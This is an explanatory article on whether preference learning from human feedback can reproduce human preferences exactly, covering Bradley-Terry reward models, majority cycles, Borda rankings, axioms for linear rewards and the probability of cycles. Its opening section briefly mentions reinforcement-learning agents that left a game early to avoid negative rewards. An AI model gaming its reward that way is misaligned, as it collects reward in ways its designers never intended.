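# Can preference learning from human feedback exactly match human preferences?

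## What it would mean to match human preferences exactly

Preference learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgments. A developer shows people two responses to the same prompt, records which one they prefer, and adjusts the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers apply after the model's initial training on large amounts of text.

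Preference learning grew out of a difficulty with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Someone has to specify that reward, and the program can collect it in ways they never intended. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. In 2011, two research groups independently proposed inferring the objective from qualitative feedback such as comparisons. This suits open-ended text because, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out, people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can spell out what makes it good.

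People also disagree about which answer is good, and the size of the disagreement can matter as much as its direction. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and they worry that a model with the wrong proportions would give it bad advice. Whether training on comparisons can reproduce human preferences exactly depends heavily on what "exactly" means, and the literature uses at least four different standards.

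### From comparisons to a tuned model

The usual pipeline starts with a pretrained language model that the developer has fine-tuned on good sample answers. For each prompt, the developer draws two responses from this model, and a human labeller picks the one they prefer. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the prompt is "Please suggest a drink", and one response suggests coffee and the other tea. The dataset stores the prompt, the winning response and the losing one. Labellers sometimes rank a longer list of responses, and developers often break these rankings up into pairs.

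The preference probability P(y over y') is the share of people who prefer response y to response y' for a given prompt. If 70 per cent of people would choose the coffee answer over the tea answer, then P(coffee over tea) is 0.7 and P(tea over coffee) is 0.3. One response "beats" another when more than half of people prefer it.

From the records the developer fits a reward model, a function r that gives each response a single number. To connect numbers with choices, the standard method assumes the Bradley-Terry model:

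P(y over y') = exp r(y) / (exp r(y) + exp r(y'))

Each response thus has a positive strength, exp r(y), and the chances of two responses winning a comparison are proportional to their strengths. Only the difference in their rewards affects these chances, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and when the gap is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the response with the higher reward wins two-thirds of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the formula as a useful approximation that often works well. It is an assumption about people, and it can be false.

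The developer fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it until the Bradley-Terry formula gives the highest possible joint probability to the choices that labellers made. For a single pair of responses, y and y', let P be the share who prefer y, and let d be the reward gap between y and y'. The average log-likelihood per comparison is P log s(d) + (1 − P) log s(−d), where s(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) is the Bradley-Terry probability that y is preferred. Its slope in d is P − s(d), so the likelihood is highest where s(d) equals P, and the fit always reproduces the true share. With three responses, the model has only two independent reward gaps with which to reproduce three shares, so it may not be able to match them all.

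The last step changes the language model itself. Its policy is the probability distribution over responses from which it samples, given a prompt; a policy might suggest coffee 70 per cent of the time and tea 30 per cent. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the objective in compact form. The developer looks for the policy with the highest value of

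average reward − tau × KL(policy, reference policy)

where the reference policy is typically the model as it stood before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own responses of log(policy probability / reference probability). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they drift apart, and the weight tau sets the price of drifting. Without such a penalty, tuning tends to exploit whatever errors the reward model contains.

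### Two small populations

We can compare methods numerically using two populations invented for illustration. Neither the populations nor the arithmetic on them comes from published work. In each population, everyone ranks the same three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. The table gives the percentage of people who hold each ranking.

| Ranking, best first | Consistent example | Cyclic example |
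|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45.0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 15.0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 25.7 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 4.3 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 6.7 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 3.3 | 0 |

The percentages in the consistent example come from the Luce model, a standard way to generate a population of rankings. In this example, A, B and C have weights 6, 3 and 1. The model generates each person's ranking by drawing a first choice with probability proportional to weight, then drawing from the remaining options in the same way until none are left. A comes first with probability 6/10 and B then comes second with probability 3/4, so 45 per cent of people rank A, B, C.

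Under this recipe, the share of people whose first choice is A is 6 divided by the total weight of 10, because the first draw picks each response with probability proportional to its weight. The first-choice shares of the three responses are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If the weights are exp r, the share for response y is exp r(y) divided by the sum of exp r over all responses. Xiao and colleagues discuss this formula under the name Plackett-Luce.

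The share of people who rank A above B depends only on the first draw that removes either of them. Both are still available at that point, with weights 6 and 3, so A goes first with probability 6/9 whether or not C has already gone. By the same reasoning, B's share against C is 3/4 and A's is 6/7. These are Bradley-Terry probabilities with exp r equal to the weights. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent model in its proofs, in which each response gets an independent, exponentially distributed random time whose rate is its weight, and the person ranks the responses from the shortest time to the longest. C's time does not affect whether A's is shorter than B's. In the table, the rankings that put A above B add up to 45 + 15 + 6.7 percent, or two thirds.

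In the cyclic example, 40 per cent of people rank the responses A, B, C, 20 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 40 per cent rank them C, A, B. The first and third groups put A above B, so A beats B with 80 per cent. In the same way, B beats C with 60 per cent, and C beats A with 60 per cent. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are pooled into majorities. The textbook version, which Liu and colleagues reproduce, has three equal groups and three majorities of two thirds. The groups here are unequal so that the first-choice shares are not all equal, with 40 per cent for A, 20 per cent for B and 40 per cent for C.

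In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences, a Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers in every pairwise comparison with another response. In the consistent example, A is the Condorcet winner because it wins 2/3 of comparisons with B and 6/7 of those with C. The cyclic example has no Condorcet winner because every response loses to another.

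The Smith set extends the idea to such cases. It is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. In the consistent example it contains only A. In the cyclic example it contains all three responses, because any smaller group has a member that loses to a response outside it. If a fourth response, D, joins the cyclic example and everyone ranks it last, the Smith set is still A, B and C. If everyone ranks D first instead, D is a Condorcet winner and forms the Smith set alone, even though A, B and C still form a cycle below it. Liu and colleagues prove that when no pair ties, there is exactly one way to divide the responses into ranked groups, each a single response or a cycle, so that every member of a higher group beats every member of a lower one. The top group is the Smith set.

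### Four meanings of an exact match

The weakest standard requires rewards to match only the direction of each majority preference. Liu and colleagues say that a reward model captures a preference if r(y) is greater than r(y') whenever a majority prefers y to y'. In the consistent example, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C meet this standard, as do rewards of 100, 2 and 1. In the cyclic example, no rewards meet it, because r(A) would have to be greater than r(B), r(B) greater than r(C), and r(C) greater than r(A). Only majority cycles prevent rewards from meeting this standard.

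Reproducing every preference probability is much harder than reproducing only the direction of each preference. If people prefer A to B 67 per cent of the time, B to C 75 per cent and A to C 86 per cent, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C get every direction right. But the Bradley-Terry formula turns those rewards into probabilities of 73, 73 and 88 per cent, all of which are wrong. Rewards of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the logarithms of 6, 3 and 1, give the correct probabilities for all three pairs.

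They can do so because the odds in the consistent example multiply along a chain, as Bradley-Terry requires. A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, so A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C, which it is. Suppose instead that A beat C with only 60 per cent and the other two shares stayed the same. Majorities would still prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and a reward model could still get every direction right, but no set of Bradley-Terry rewards could reproduce all three probabilities. Halpern and colleagues call the Bradley-Terry model "correctly specified" when its formula holds, and many guarantees about RLHF depend on that condition.

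Sometimes a model cannot meet the harder standard, matching the proportion of labellers who prefer each answer, because the training data omit those proportions. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments deliberately reduce several labellers' votes on a pair to the majority answer. The dataset then records which answer won, but not whether it won 51 or 99 per cent of the votes.

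Both standards so far are about the reward model, but users see only the tuned policy's responses, and a perfect reward model does not guarantee a faithful policy. Xiao and colleagues demonstrate this with a case in which 51 per cent of labellers prefer one of two responses. A reward model that reflects this split exactly assigns a slightly higher reward to the majority's response. A policy that maximises only average reward then gives that response every time, and the preference of the other 49 per cent has no effect on the output. In the consistent example, the same procedure yields A in 100 per cent of cases.

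This policy fails the standard of preference matching. As Xiao and colleagues define it, a policy matches preferences if it gives each response the probability exp r(y) divided by the sum of exp r over all responses. In the consistent example, these probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the same as the first-choice shares. They want this only for prompts that ask for an opinion and have no single correct answer. A model should not give wrong answers to arithmetic questions in proportion to how many people believe them. Even for matters of opinion, it is open to dispute whether preference matching is the right goal.

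The formula's shares equal the first-choice shares under the Luce model, but pairwise comparisons alone cannot establish that equality. Suppose that, in the consistent example, the 6.7 per cent who rank C, A, B switch to A, C, B, and an equal number of those who rank B, A, C switch to B, C, A. The two switches exchange A and C in opposite directions, so all three pairwise preference probabilities stay the same, but the first-choice shares for A, B and C become 66.7, 30 and 3.3 per cent. A reward model fitted to comparisons cannot separate the two populations, and the formula gives 60, 30 and 10 per cent for both. A policy that matches the formula therefore cannot also match the first choices of the altered population.

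The cyclic example also shows that a policy can match first-choice shares without matching pairwise preferences. A policy that produces A, B and C 40, 20 and 40 per cent of the time, respectively, matches the first-choice shares exactly. But it produces C twice as often as B, although 60 per cent of people prefer B to C. Treating those frequencies as strengths in the Bradley-Terry formula would imply that people prefer C to B by two to one.

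Finally, "matching preferences" can mean choosing the policy that gives people the greatest average benefit. This standard depends on how much people care, which comparisons do not record. In the consistent example, two thirds of people prefer A to B. If each of them gains one unit from getting A instead of B, while each person in the remaining third loses five, B is better by one unit on average. If everyone cares equally, A is better, but the comparisons are the same in both cases.

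Because the standards differ, a proof about one can leave the others open or even imply the opposite result for them. Condorcet consistency, for example, requires a method to always produce the Condorcet winner when there is one. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a class of training methods based on games between policies. It proves that many of them are Condorcet consistent and that the class cannot in general achieve preference matching. These results are compatible because the two standards require different outputs. On the consistent example, a Condorcet-consistent method must give A 100 per cent of the time, whereas a preference-matching policy must give it 60 per cent of the time, so a method that meets the first standard cannot meet the second.

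Impossibility results about reward models do not necessarily apply to policies. No reward model can represent the cyclic example, but a policy can still produce 40, 20 and 40 per cent. A developer could obtain those numbers by asking each person to name a favourite, without using a reward model or pairwise comparisons.

### Perfect data and perfect training

The theorems in this area mostly assume that the preference probabilities are known without error, every response can have whatever reward the fit requires, the language model can represent any distribution over responses, and training finds the best policy under its objective. Xiao and colleagues state the last two as working hypotheses. These assumptions apply to every result below unless it states its own conditions. They strengthen the impossibility results, because a method that cannot match preferences with unlimited data and perfect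 training will not match them with more labels. The positive results are weaker because they may not hold when data are limited and training is imperfect.

Xiao and colleagues cite two annotation projects in which disagreement, among labellers or between labellers and researchers, ran at 23 and 37 per cent. Some of that is genuine difference of opinion, which preference matching tries to preserve, and some is error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists systematic errors: labellers tend to mistake longer answers for more helpful ones, and can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one. A policy that matched such labels exactly would reproduce the errors along with the opinions. The tuned policy may also produce responses unlike any in the comparison data, which the reward model has little basis for scoring.

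*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a single score fitted to many people's comparisons also depends on which pairs the developer sampled and which loss function they used. This dependence disappears when the Bradley-Terry model is correctly specified and the data are unlimited, because one set of rewards then fits every pair. If the model is wrong, the choice of pairs affects which errors remain after fitting.

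People may not always have a preference to match. Psychological research suggests that they often construct an answer on the spot, influenced by wording and context, especially on complex questions about values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues from this research that annotation responses often express no real preference, and that researchers should check for this before debating how to combine the responses. P(y over y') is still formally defined, since some share of people will always pick y when asked. But if different instructions would have produced a different share, a policy that matched the recorded share exactly would reflect the wording of the instructions as well as the people who responded.

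## A single reward score fitted to comparisons

Even if people have settled preferences and the developer knows every preference probability exactly, a reward model may be unable to reproduce those probabilities, because it gives each response a single number, while preferences are between pairs of responses. Sometimes it cannot meet even the weakest standard, which is to give the higher reward to the response the majority prefers in every pair. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair ties, rewards that meet this standard exist if and only if there is no majority cycle.

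### Why only cycles stand in the way

One direction of the proof is immediate because, as in the cyclic example, rewards cannot fall at every step of a cycle, however long, and still return to their starting value.

For the other direction, suppose that there is no cycle. Liu and colleagues arrange the responses in a line in which each one beats the next. We can always build such a line by adding responses one at a time, placing each new response directly in front of the first one it beats, or at the back if it beats none. The new response loses to everything ahead of it, so the line remains valid. If any response in the finished line beat an earlier one, those two and the responses between them would form a cycle, which contradicts our assumption. So every response beats all those behind it, and any rewards that decrease from front to back agree with every majority preference.

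If no two responses tie, a developer can check for cycles by looking at the responses three at a time. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Then compare B with D. If B wins, A, B and D form a cycle, and if D wins, B, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three. With ten responses, there would be 120 triples to check. The check can miss cycles when there are ties. If B tied with D and A tied with C, the four responses would still form a cycle, but no three of them would.

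The proof uses only the order of the rewards, so it applies to any model that gives each response one score, whether the model turns scores into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula or another one.

Arrow's theorem, the most famous impossibility result in social choice, concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no such rule can respect every unanimous preference, avoid making one person a dictator, and rank each pair solely according to how people rank that pair (a condition known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives). Because the theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible population, a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular population will cause trouble. Developers can use the theorem of Liu and colleagues for this, because it applies to one set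 of majorities at a time.

### When one score can reproduce the probabilities

To match the probabilities as well, the odds must multiply along a chain, as they do in the consistent example. Their logarithms, which equal the reward gaps under the Bradley-Terry model, therefore add up. For three responses, this amounts to

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)

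Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write the condition as a requirement that the log-odds around any loop of three responses sum to zero. If this holds for every loop, we can find the rewards by setting r(A) to zero and giving each other response its log-odds against A. The loop through A, y and y' then ensures that r(y) − r(y') equals the log-odds of y over y'. This assumes that no preference is unanimous, since a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite reward gap.

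In the consistent example, the left side is 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/7 and the right side is 1/3 × 1/4 × 6/7. Both equal 1/14. In the cyclic example, the left side is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.288 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032, so they differ by a factor of nine.

The earlier variation in which A beats C only 60 per cent of the time has no cycle, but it also fails the condition because the two products are 0.2 and 0.05. The condition gets harder to meet as the number of responses grows. Ten responses have 45 preference probabilities but only nine independent reward gaps, so real preferences are unlikely to satisfy it exactly.

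### What the fit does when the condition fails

Maximum likelihood still returns rewards, and we can work out how they rank the responses. Suppose labellers compare all pairs equally often. Raising r(A) alone changes the prediction for every pair that includes A. The slope of the log-likelihood in r(A) is proportional to the sum of A's true win shares over those pairs minus the sum of its predicted win shares. At the best fit this slope is zero, so each response's predicted total equals its true total.

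That total is the Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the eighteenth century. If one response has a higher reward than another, it has a higher predicted chance of beating any third response and a better than even predicted chance of beating the other, so its predicted total is higher. Since predicted and true totals agree, the fitted rewards rank the responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024). The result requires that each response's reward can be set independently and that the best fit is finite.

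In the cyclic example, the Borda scores are 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C. The fitted rewards are about 0.27, −0.27 and 0, which lead to these predictions:

| Comparison | True share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The fitted scores rank A first, although 60 per cent of people prefer C to A, and C second, although 60 per cent prefer B to C. Any ranking of a three-way cycle has to reverse at least one majority, but this one reverses two, while the order A, B, C would have reversed only one. Maximum likelihood does not select that order because it penalises errors in the predicted shares and does not count reversed majorities.

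The three errors are all the same size, about 0.17, because the fit must match each response's total. If it underestimates A against B, it must overestimate A against C by the same amount. Matching C's total then requires an equal error between C and B. With three responses, whatever the rewards cannot explain is split equally among the three pairs.

The fit can also rank responses incorrectly when suitable rewards exist. Liu and colleagues give an example with five labellers and three responses, X, Y and Z. Two labellers rank them X, Y, Z and three rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. Rewards that put Z first, X second and Y third would match every majority. But the Borda scores are 1.4 for X, 0.4 for Y and 1.2 for Z, so the fit puts X first. It predicts that 58 per cent prefer X to Z, but only 40 per cent do. A policy that maximised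 only this reward would always produce X.

The fit ranks X above Z because all five labellers prefer X to Y, which lifts X's total above Z's. If we delete Y from the data, the fit correctly predicts that 60 per cent of labellers prefer Z to X. So the fitted order of X and Z depends on a third response, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

It is less clear whether X is a bad choice, since nobody ranks X last, while two of the five labellers rank Z last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses over those backed by a narrow majority, and note the usual complaint that it can reward blandness. One could reasonably prefer X for its broad acceptability, but it would be harder to say that choosing X matches the majority preference between X and Z.

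### Which comparisons the developer collects

The calculation so far assumes that all pairs appear equally often. More generally, Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as the chance that it is preferred to another response drawn from the distribution used for the comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry condition fails, changing that distribution can change which response ranks first.

In the cyclic example, any of the three responses can come first, depending on how often each is drawn, even though the people and their rankings stay the same. Suppose the developer draws both sides of each comparison independently and counts a response's comparison with itself as a tie. If A, B and C make up 50, 10 and 40 per cent of the draws, their scores are 0.49, 0.39 and 0.54, so C comes first. If they make up 10, 20 and 70 per cent, their scores are 0.49, 0.54 and 0.49, so B comes first.

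Near-duplicate responses are a practical concern because developers usually sample candidate responses from a language model, which may produce one answer in a dozen phrasings and another only once. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that adding near-duplicates can substantially change the rewards that a standard Bradley-Terry fit assigns. Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so that many paraphrases together count for little more than one response. Their guarantee assumes that preferences change smoothly as responses change, and it depends on the chosen measure of distance. The weighting makes the ranking more stable, but a single score still cannot represent cyclic preferences.

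If a developer reduces the votes on each pair to a majority label before fitting, the rewards follow another rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. With the five labellers, this puts Z first, with two wins. In the cyclic example, each response wins one contest, so all three get the same reward and the fitted model predicts 50 per cent for every pair, including the one that people split 80 to 20.

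### Rewards computed from features

A real reward model computes the reward from features of the text, so changing the score of one response changes the scores of others. In the simplest version, a linear model, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with the same weights for every response.

A linear reward can rank the responses wrongly even in the consistent example. Suppose length is the only feature, B is the shortest response, C is the longest, and A is exactly halfway between them. A linear reward either rises or falls with length, so A can never come first. The Bradley-Terry fit makes reward fall with length and ranks the responses B, A, C, although two thirds of people prefer A to B. Adding a second feature that took A off the line between B and C would make any rewards possible again. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy,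 2026) observes that a linear reward can produce every ranking as long as the number of responses is at most one more than the number of features and the features are in general position (no response is redundant in the way that A is here). Developers have far more responses than features, so they don't meet this condition.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests linear rewards against two requirements. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some linear reward ranks every pair of responses as the majority does, the method finds a reward with that ranking. The paper assumes that each person's own ranking comes from some linear reward and that the data include every person's complete ranking. Even in this favourable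 setting, it proves that the Bradley-Terry fit can fail both requirements. So can any method that minimises a loss from a broad class of convex functions, including the hinge loss used in many classifiers.

The failure of Pareto optimality is more surprising, because it never happens in a fit with unrestricted rewards, where a unanimously preferred response always has the higher Borda score. In a version of their counterexample, each response has two features. Two thirds of people score a response by the sum of its features, and the other third care only that the first feature is low. The majority ranks three responses with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in that order, and the minority ranks them in reverse.

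By symmetry, the best-fitting rewards for these three responses are evenly spaced. The first features (2, 1 and 0) are also evenly spaced, but the second features (1, 1 and 0) are not, so the fit puts all its weight on the first feature. We now add a close copy of each response, with the copy of the third at (−0.01, 0.03). The majority scores this copy 0.02 and the minority scores it 0.01, so both groups prefer it to the original, which both score zero. But the copy's first feature is lower than the original's, so its fitted reward is lower too. Adding the copies changes the best weights slightly, but if the copies are close enough, the change is too small to correct the error. Majority consistency fails in the same example, because the larger group's ranking agrees with every majority and comes from a linear reward.

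Nasipuri and colleagues report an incorrect parameter value in the original proof, but say that correcting it is enough to establish the theorem.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to the way disagreement limits the size of the weights. When people disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss because it makes somebody's choice look very unlikely, so the weights can't grow too large. Within that limit, pairs that are common, or whose features differ a lot, have the most influence on the fit, while a unanimous preference between two nearly identical responses has very little.

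Pareto optimality matters more when there are few voters, since thousands of labellers rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic in which written principles guide the comparisons. If we treat each principle as a voter, there may be only a handful of voters, and unanimity becomes common. A violation would mean that one response gets a lower reward than another even though it is more helpful, more honest and less harmful.

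### Whether better features help

More flexible rewards do not remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both requirements can still fail when the reward is a polynomial in the features, whatever the limit on its degree. Their counterexample needs only two features and three voters, but the number of responses grows with the degree k as k(k + 1) + 2, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. A polynomial of high enough degree can fit any given finite set of responses, but for every degree there is a larger set on which the requirements fail. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove a similar failure of Pareto optimality for small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of the parameters.

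They also find that linear rewards do satisfy Pareto optimality when the compared pairs differ in every direction of the feature space equally often and by the same amount. Real datasets will not meet this condition, though a developer could get closer to it by choosing or reweighting comparisons. Even then, majority consistency can fail.

Dong and colleagues argue that richer features also have a drawback. They compare a reward model's loss with that of an ideal predictor that gives the true probability of every preference, and split the difference exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from differences between responses that the features don't capture. The agreement cost comes from preferences that, as represented by those features, no single score can reproduce.

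We can calculate both parts of the excess loss for the cyclic example, with each response equally likely to appear on either side of a comparison. If the features cannot distinguish any of the responses, the excess loss is 0.052, all of it embedding loss. If they separate B but treat A and C as identical, it is 0.043, still all embedding loss. If they distinguish all three, the best reward has an excess loss of 0.040, all of it agreement cost. The preferences are cyclic in all three cases, but the cycle shows up as agreement cost only when the features distinguish every response.

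Their main theorem puts a lower bound on the excess loss:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (L²/2) × Q

Here e is the average squared error in the preference probabilities caused by merging responses. Q is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least 1/2 + δ, with each cycle weighted by the smallest value of P(1 − P) among its three pairs. L is log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). The theorem applies to rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than the preferences seen through the features. For the cyclic example with fully distinct responses and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.003, while the true minimum is 0.040. So the bound is enough to prove that some loss must remain, but it can be far below the actual amount.

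Dong and colleagues measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on synthetic data and on three real datasets, covering jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues. As they added feature dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so they conclude that the richest representation can be the wrong choice.

If the richer features preserve every distinction that the poorer ones make, however, any reward available with the poorer features is also available with the richer ones. Adding features can therefore never increase the total loss, given unlimited data, perfect training and no restriction on the rewards. In the cyclic example, the total falls from 0.052 to 0.043 to 0.040 as features are added. When the total rises, the cause must be limited data, imperfect fitting or a restriction on the rewards. These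 problems occur in practice, but they are different from the impossibility of representing a cycle.

### Designing a linear reward to respect majorities

A developer could replace the Bradley-Terry loss, but simply switching to majority labels is not enough. Ge and colleagues show that any linear method that uses only majorities must violate Pareto optimality in some case. They propose a rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, trying responses in order of how many majority contests they win, and accepts a response only if some linear reward could put it there while respecting every unanimous preference. The rule relies on the assumption that each person's ranking comes from a linear reward. Without that assumption, there may be no linear reward that respects all the unanimous preferences, and then the rule cannot fill even the first place.

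Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption and measure how far a linear reward falls short. They add an individual correction to each response's reward, and find the smallest total correction that puts the preferred response ahead by a fixed margin in every unanimous pair and every majority pair. If the majorities form cycles, they first discard enough majorities to break them. In the cyclic example, discarding C's majority over A would leave the order A, B, C. For m responses, the smallest total is at most the margin times m²/4, and in some cases it is at least half that. If the total is zero, a linear reward can meet the margin in all these pairs without corrections. A positive total may mean only that the developer chose too large a margin.

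Each correction belongs to a particular response, so it can't be used to score new ones. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for the pairs it gets wrong, and the developer keeps only that part. Nasipuri and colleagues tested this version on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They used 500 of these groups, with 2,000 statements and 768 features. The ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed 17.51 per cent of the majority preferences that remained after they had broken the cycles, while their method reversed 1.39 per cent. For unanimous preferences, the figures were 2.24 and 0.44 per cent.

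This is a large improvement, and it suggests that many of the reversals came from the loss function, since both methods used the same features. But the percentages count errors on the comparisons used for fitting, so they do not measure how well either reward would rank new statements. The measure also favours the new method, which directly penalises pairs in the wrong order, whereas the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to predict proportions.

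### Models that take both responses as input

The other option is a pairwise preference model, which doesn't give each response its own score. It takes the prompt and both responses as input and estimates P(y over y') directly. For the cyclic example, it can return 0.8 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A, because the log-odds don't have to sum to zero around the cycle. Liu and colleagues point out that such a model can represent any set of preference probabilities. In Dong and colleagues' terms, the agreement cost disappears, and only the loss from responses that the model cannot tell apart remains.

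A sufficiently flexible pairwise model therefore removes the limit on representation, but it has much more to learn. For a hundred responses, a reward model has to learn 99 independent reward gaps, while a pairwise model has to learn 4,950 preference probabilities. The reward model fills in missing comparisons by assuming that preferences follow a single scale, and if that assumption is roughly right, it can make good predictions from little data. A pairwise model has to learn such regularities from the comparisons, and with noisy data it may predict cycles that do not exist in the population.

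Pairwise models are also limited by what pairwise data can show. Even a perfect pairwise model can't distinguish the two populations in the earlier variation on the consistent example, which had identical preference probabilities but different first-choice shares. The probabilities also don't measure how strongly anyone feels. A reward model at least identifies a highest-scoring response, but a perfect pairwise model of the cyclic example has no obvious winner, so the developer still needs a rule for turning 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 into a policy.

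## How often majority preferences form cycles

A single score can agree with every majority unless the majorities form a cycle. In a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu and colleagues prove that if m labellers each draw a ranking of n responses at random, independently of one another, the probability that their majorities contain a cycle approaches 1 as n grows. However, these cycles arise in the small panel of labellers and need not exist in the population they come from.

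### Few labellers, many responses

The simplest assumption is that each of the n! possible rankings is equally likely, which social choice theorists call impartial culture. For any panel of at least three labellers and any set of at least three responses, Liu and colleagues prove that

P(cycle) ≥ 1 − c1 exp(−c2 n)

where c1 and c2 are positive constants that depend on neither m nor n. They prove a bound of the same form for the Luce model, provided that every response's weight lies between two fixed positive numbers, A and B. In that case the constants depend on m, A and B.

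A panel of three labellers shows why the chance of avoiding cycles falls exponentially with the number of responses. Three responses form a cycle only if one labeller ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, or if all three rankings are reversed. Under impartial culture, this happens in 12 of 216 equally likely combinations, or 5.6 per cent. If the n responses are divided into separate groups of three, each labeller's order within one group is independent of their order within the others, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). This is 56 per cent for 30 responses and 0.3 per cent for 300. The chance of avoiding all cycles is lower because cycles can also run across groups. Thirty responses contain 4,060 triples, of which about 226 are cyclic on average.

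In an earlier model that Liu and colleagues attribute to Blin (1973), each response has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred to any other, and individuals need not have consistent rankings. If each majority is an independent coin toss, three responses form a cycle a quarter of the time. Requiring consistent individual rankings therefore makes cycles much rarer, but it can't prevent them when there are many responses.

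### How often one response beats all the others

A Condorcet winner can exist even when the responses below it form a cycle, so winners disappear more slowly than cycles appear. Under the Luce model with bounded weights, Liu and colleagues prove that a panel of m labellers has a Condorcet winner with probability of order

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three labellers the exponent is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, and for five it is 1 − 5/3 = −2/3. It approaches −1 as an odd panel grows, and it equals −1 for every even panel. Ignoring the logarithms, a hundred times as many responses make a winner about 10 times less likely with three labellers, 22 times less likely with five, and almost 100 times less likely with a very large panel.

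Garman and Kamien conjectured in 1968 that, under impartial culture, the probability of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as the number of options, n, grows. May (1971) proved this, with an upper bound of order n^(−1/2) for any group of three or more voters, and derived the limiting formula for three voters. That formula is about 2.78/√n, which gives 28 per cent for 100 options and 9 per cent for 1,000. The rate for larger groups was unknown for about fifty years, until Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found it for every odd number of voters. Liu and colleagues extended that rate to unequal weights.

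We can recover the exponent with a rough argument. Take one response, y, as the candidate winner, and for each labeller collect the set of responses that this labeller prefers to y. If any response appears in at least half of these sets, y is not a Condorcet winner. With three labellers, let x1, x2 and x3 be the sizes of the sets as fractions of all the other responses. Under impartial culture, each fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When the fractions are small, the expected number of responses that appear in at least two sets is about

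n(x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3)

and y has a reasonable chance of winning only if this number is not much more than 1. For the most part, that requires all three fractions to be around 1/√n or smaller, which happens with probability of order n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so we multiply by n and get n^(−1/2). For a general panel, with l = ⌈m/2⌉, each fraction must be around n^(−1/l) or smaller, and the same steps give n^(1 − m/l).

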